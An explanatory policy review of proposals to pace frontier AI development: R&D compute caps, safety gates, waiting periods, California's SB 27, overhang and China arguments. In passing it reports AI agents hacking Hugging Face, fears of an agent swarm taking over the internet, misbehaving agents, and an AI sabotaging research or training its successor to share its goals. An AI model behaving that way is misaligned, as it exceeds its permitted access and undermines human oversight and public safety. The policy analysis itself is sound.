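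A week later, Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US to slow its own companies:

1. Pause all work on making frontier models more capable, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. That would leave 5% for everything else.
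3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors enforce it.

They would start with the pause as a stopgap, then use either minimum shares or older models, and move to the risk limit once assessors were ready. They had worked on these ideas for less than a week and called them tentative. The 1% figure is only an example, and a permissive one, since it would allow about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

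*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies must slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having democratic countries agree on limits, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

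*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier more generally. The essay came out on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

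Companies can't easily arrange a joint slowdown among themselves, because agreements between competitors to limit output usually lead to lawsuits. An essay in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

It is less clear that the government has the powers it needs. Lifland and Halstead's team thinks the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that no existing US statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The June order against Anthropic shows that officials can interpret export controls very broadly, but it suspended access to two models, which is very different from telling a company how to divide up its chips. Congress or a state would probably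 have to pass a new law.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to try some form of pacing soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but expects blunt measures, such as shutting down a lab or two, unless there is a better design. Leicht divides the alternatives into three kinds: input limits, which reduce the resources put into AI development; safety gates, which developers must pass before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time.

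### Input limits: capping research compute

The leading input limit is an R&D compute cap, which restricts the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. The company keeps all its chips and uses the rest for customers and safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how to enforce one:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long and with which data or model.
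2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it didn't count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In their example, an unrestricted company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. Suppose a law caps research at 15%. If the company's total compute grows $r$-fold a year, its research compute trails the level it would otherwise have had by

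$$t = \frac{\ln(0.64/0.15)}{\ln r}$$

years. That is about 11 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 19 months if it grows 2.5-fold. Research slows at once, but research compute then grows as fast as before, unless the government keeps lowering the cap.

Dean and Larsen say that the basic audit isn't strong enough for companies with a good reason to cheat. A company could leave chips out of the log, do its research on somebody else's computers, or label capabilities work as safety work. Mislabeling might not require lying, because the line between the two is blurry and staff would learn which descriptions keep a project out of the count. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Under a 15% cap, a company that hid 6% of its total compute could use 21% for research, which is 40% more than the law allows.

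A percentage cap also favours companies with large businesses, because a company can do more research under the cap by attracting more customers or buying more chips. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to customers. He adds that a cynic might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

### Safety gates

Amodei puts more weight on safety gates. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Licensed outside testers would supply much of the evidence.

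How much a gate slows AI development depends on whether models can pass its tests. If every model passes, there is no slowdown, and if nobody knows how to pass, the gate works as a ban. When the tests are good, this is an advantage, because developers can move quickly where it is safe. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues point out that companies would even have a reason to adopt safer methods that were ten times less efficient.

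Current tests aren't very good, because developers can game them and assessors may honestly disagree about what a result means. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls whatever the procedure. In August, the AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk limit the best system. It now argues that a risk limit is the wrong way to pace AI for now and prefers compute caps, which need less judgement.

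### Speed limits and waiting periods

The simplest speed limit is a minimum time between generations of frontier models. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that outsiders could easily check compliance because release dates are public, and that each side could speed up again if the other cheated. But a company could obey the rule and still use an unreleased model to build the next one. This gap is serious because AI's role in AI research is the main reason for pacing. A regulator could also test unreleased models, but that brings back the problem of companies gaming the tests.

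A waiting period restricts internal use directly. For a set time after a company finishes training a model, it can test and secure the model, but its researchers have to keep using older models to write code and run experiments. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could extend the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

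A short wait has a limited effect because the older model is nearly as good. If time horizons double every $d$ days, a model that is $w$ days older has a time horizon shorter by a fraction

$$1 - 2^{-w/d}$$

At the recent doubling time of about 110 days, this comes to 8% for a wait of 14 days, 43% for 90 days and 82% for nine months. The loss from a given wait is larger when progress is faster, so a waiting period, unlike a compute cap, automatically becomes stricter as AI research speeds up.

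Companies would look for ways around the restriction. One could improve a model in many small steps and claim that no single step made it significantly more capable. It could also sell the new model to a startup, let the startup do the research, and buy the results. To see which model did which work, an inspector would need the same kind of logs as for a compute cap.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that governments should ideally combine them. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would matter more once AI was doing most of the research.

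### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on December 8 that combines the two measures. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both would start on April 1, 2027, and apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past year and have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The waiting period would restart whenever the developer changed the model's weights, which would make the wait harder to avoid through small updates. During the wait, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell it or use it for safety and security, but not for frontier research.

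The two most important numbers, the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait, are still blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

Lifland and his co-authors, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, would like it to pass but think it has a large loophole. Neither measure covers models trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a company could use small new models for its research. They think such a model can probably already outperform the larger, older ones that would be available under a wait of several months. That depends on the rate of catch-up progress. Even at 60-fold a year, it would take 11 months before a model below the threshold could match one trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so a wait of several months would still have some effect. But a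 company that could distil its newest model into a small one might reach that level much sooner.

Enforcement would also start late. Developers wouldn't need independent verification of their compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator couldn't audit them before then. At the trend rate, frontier training compute would grow 11-fold in those 18 months. Developers could choose how to measure their compute. Fines would be civil, up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation per day.

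The proposed start date is less than four months after the bill's introduction. SB 53, which asked much less of developers, took a year.

### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with its forecasting model, which simulates how AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock separately ran the takeoff part of the same model. The middle columns of the table show Lifland's median delays, and the last column shows Gould and Bostock's results.

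| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed by more than the wait itself, because each generation of models starts helping with the next one later than it otherwise would. The delays are still modest because, according to Gould and Bostock, researchers carry on with the best model they already have. In his first essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. On these figures, his waiting period would add less than half a year.

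The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the takeoff. Lifland describes the results for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions with high uncertainty. The agreement between the two sets of figures doesn't add much confidence because both come from the same model. That model's August forecasts also apparently missed the later speed-up in research. The results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how many weeks each would gain.

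The median estimate of the slowdown from Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company postponed one training run but didn't stop its research, so it could keep improving its methods. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the delay may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors but hardly change when somebody reaches a dangerous capability. It could still be worthwhile for its stated purpose of protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment.

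A strict compute cap would cause a longer delay. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This is close to the setback in research compute from such a cap, which is 11 to 19 months. But no such law exists, and January is only weeks away.

### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a slowdown argue that it only stores up progress for later. While a limit holds, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the limit ends, developers can use all of these chips and methods at once, and capabilities jump. This unused potential is called an overhang. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that society would miss the chance to learn from weaker systems. In the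 extreme case, the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on a home computer, by which point nobody can govern it.

If a government lifts a 15% cap after two years, the company in Dean and Larsen's example can immediately raise its research compute 4.3-fold, which equals about 11 months of growth at fivefold a year. But it still has no more compute than it would have had without the cap. An overhang speeds up progress after the limit ends, but doesn't by itself make any capability arrive earlier than it would have without the slowdown.

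How much the extra speed matters depends partly on whether people keep investing. If a full halt left little use for new chips, companies would buy fewer of them, but a cap that shifts chips to serving customers keeps the money coming in. So the policies companies would accept most easily probably also leave the largest stock of chips.

Another is whether research on methods continues. Many past innovations needed only small experiments, which a cap on large training runs wouldn't stop. A cap on all capabilities research would stop these experiments too, as long as the company logged them honestly. Ideas from companies and countries not covered by the cap would still accumulate.

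The jump also depends on how the limit ends. A government could raise the cap by about 13% a month, from 15% to 17%, then 19% and so on, to spread the 4.3-fold increase over a year. The main difficulty is political, because if an election or a lawsuit removes the cap, it will end all at once.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses an admittedly naive model in which a takeoff can be gentler if it comes early, but investing more to bring it forward will probably make it faster. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion, which opponents of a slowdown sometimes draw, that it would be safer to go faster now, while there are fewer chips to exploit.

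The overhang argument is strongest against a long halt that covers only some developers and ends suddenly, but it is weak against a 60-day waiting period because little overhang can build up in that time.

### Slow down now or later?

Part of the case for slowing down soon is that a slowdown would be easier to enforce now, while a handful of companies lead the field and people still do enough of the research for an auditor to follow it. Leicht expects auditing to get harder, because even evaluators inside a company will struggle to understand what is happening once AI systems quickly build their own successors. Lifland and Halstead's group adds that making companies use older models for research would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage that research or train the next model to share its own goals.

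An early slowdown also gives governments time to negotiate. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

The main argument for waiting to slow down is that safety researchers learn more from better models. Amodei uses it to explain why he didn't support a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. But if the models of late 2027 are better still, the same argument favours saving some of the delay for them.

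In Bostrom's model, safety improves at a moderate rate before anyone has human-level general AI. Once the system exists, researchers can test it and use it to help them, so safety improves very quickly for some weeks or months. It keeps improving fast for perhaps a year, and then the easy gains run out. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best plan is therefore to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some cases, it is worth speeding up development beforehand.

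A simplified version shows what drives the length of the pause. Let $P(t)$ be the chance that launching at time $t$ kills everyone, and $m$ the yearly chance that a person dies of something else while waiting. If life after a successful launch is very long, people alive today should keep waiting as long as

$$-\frac{dP}{dt} > m\,(1-P)$$

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so the annual risk of death, $m$, is about 2.5%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year is worth waiting only if it cuts that risk by more than two percentage points. Such a cut is easy to achieve during the burst of fast safety progress but hard afterward. If safety progress before the burst cuts the risk by less than two points a year, an early pause causes more deaths than it prevents.

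Bostrom's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. He counts only people who are alive now, but for anyone who also cares about future generations, the deaths from waiting weigh much less against the chance of losing the whole future. He also assumes that somebody will be able to pause at the right moment, with a finished system and rivals close behind, which may be the hardest time to stop.

So the choice can depend on just two quantities, neither of which anyone has measured. If a month of delay is $k$ times as useful later as it is now, and $p$ is the chance that governments can still impose it then, waiting is better when $kp > 1$. For someone who thinks safety research will be three times as productive later, waiting is better if $p$ is above a third.

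Governments could act on $p$ directly. If in 2027 companies set up the logs needed for a compute cap, an agency could later impose or tighten one without first spending months on auditing. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similarly useful because it lets the company practise the procedure.

An early slowdown that seems pointless could also lower $p$. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may be less willing to pause again when it matters. But that time may come soon. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now May 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27*. If that is right, a bill that takes effect in April 2027 isn't early. If Erdil's median of 2040 is closer, a severe cap in 2027 would give up a lot of useful AI in exchange for research that better models would later make easy.

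### How far China limits the timing

A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. The US lead over China has averaged about seven months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12. If each month of American delay shortened that lead by a month, the US could slow down by less than a year in total before losing its lead, and would have good reason to save the slowdown for the most dangerous period.

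The exchange rate is probably better than one for one. Lifland and Halstead's team argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose China slows by a fraction $s$ of any American slowdown. A lead of $L$ months then allows a delay of

$$D = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

With a seven-month lead and $s = 0.5$, the US could slow down by 14 months before China caught up. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and $s$ would fall if Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

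Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people worry about the US lead in AI research when its lead in compute matters more. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage worth years, while its research lead is worth months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The company could therefore give up its research lead, match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips, and use the rest for safety and customers. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI.

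Parrack also doubts that rushing is faster. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, so time spent on security protects it. This weakens the case for saving the lead until the best moment to use it, because it may be lost while a government waits.

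The compute argument depends on export controls continuing to work. China could also pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. And if a new method made compute much less important, the US would have given up the lead that mattered.

It is unclear how Beijing would react to an American pause. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a start, but countries can share incident reports without slowing AI development. Lifland hopes that China would see a pause as a sign of good faith. Chinese leaders might instead see a chance to catch up, or suspect that the US was continuing in secret. Like the Soviet Union in 1964, China also has reason to refuse a freeze that would keep the US ahead. Verified compute figures could ease the suspicion, but they would not remove this reason to refuse.

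*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both.

### Critics on both sides

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit. Each company spends heavily on research largely because its rivals do, so a law that capped this spending for everyone could raise profits across the industry, roughly as a cartel would. A company that had just sold shares to the public would benefit too. But SB 27 applies only to the biggest spenders, so it wouldn't directly burden a startup. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and someone trying to write an easy rule for the industry would be unlikely to ask for either.

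Sacks also doubts that AI improving itself will lead to runaway progress. Leicht reads his position as a reason to use more compute for products and less for potentially uncontrollable self-improvement. An R&D compute cap would require something similar, so even a sceptic might accept one if companies adopted it voluntarily.

People who expect great benefits from AI object that people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he calculates that if a successful launch raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 1,400 years, launching immediately would increase the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this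 sort of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy, but in a discussion of the paper, one critic predicted that people would quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Someone replied that counting only existing people isn't the correct view overall, but defended it as one part of a more plausible view.

Someone who wants both safety and speed might prefer to take compute for safety work from customers rather than from capabilities research. Gan has extended the analysis of safety funding to compare the two. In the model, shifting customers' compute to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, without changing when capabilities arrive. Of the policies Gan tested, the best one that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further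 percentage point. If that held in reality, slowing the frontier would add very little. But in the model, safety depends mainly on compute. Legislators, diplomats and hospital IT departments also need time to prepare, and more compute for an AI company's safety team doesn't help them do that.

Others think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. But he objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages other companies to race too. He also considers the example itself woefully inadequate.

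Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take a slowdown of many years, longer than any American lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Larsen and Dean say the extra year their cap might provide would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. A year is a short time to agree on such a treaty, let alone to find the smallest clusters of chips.
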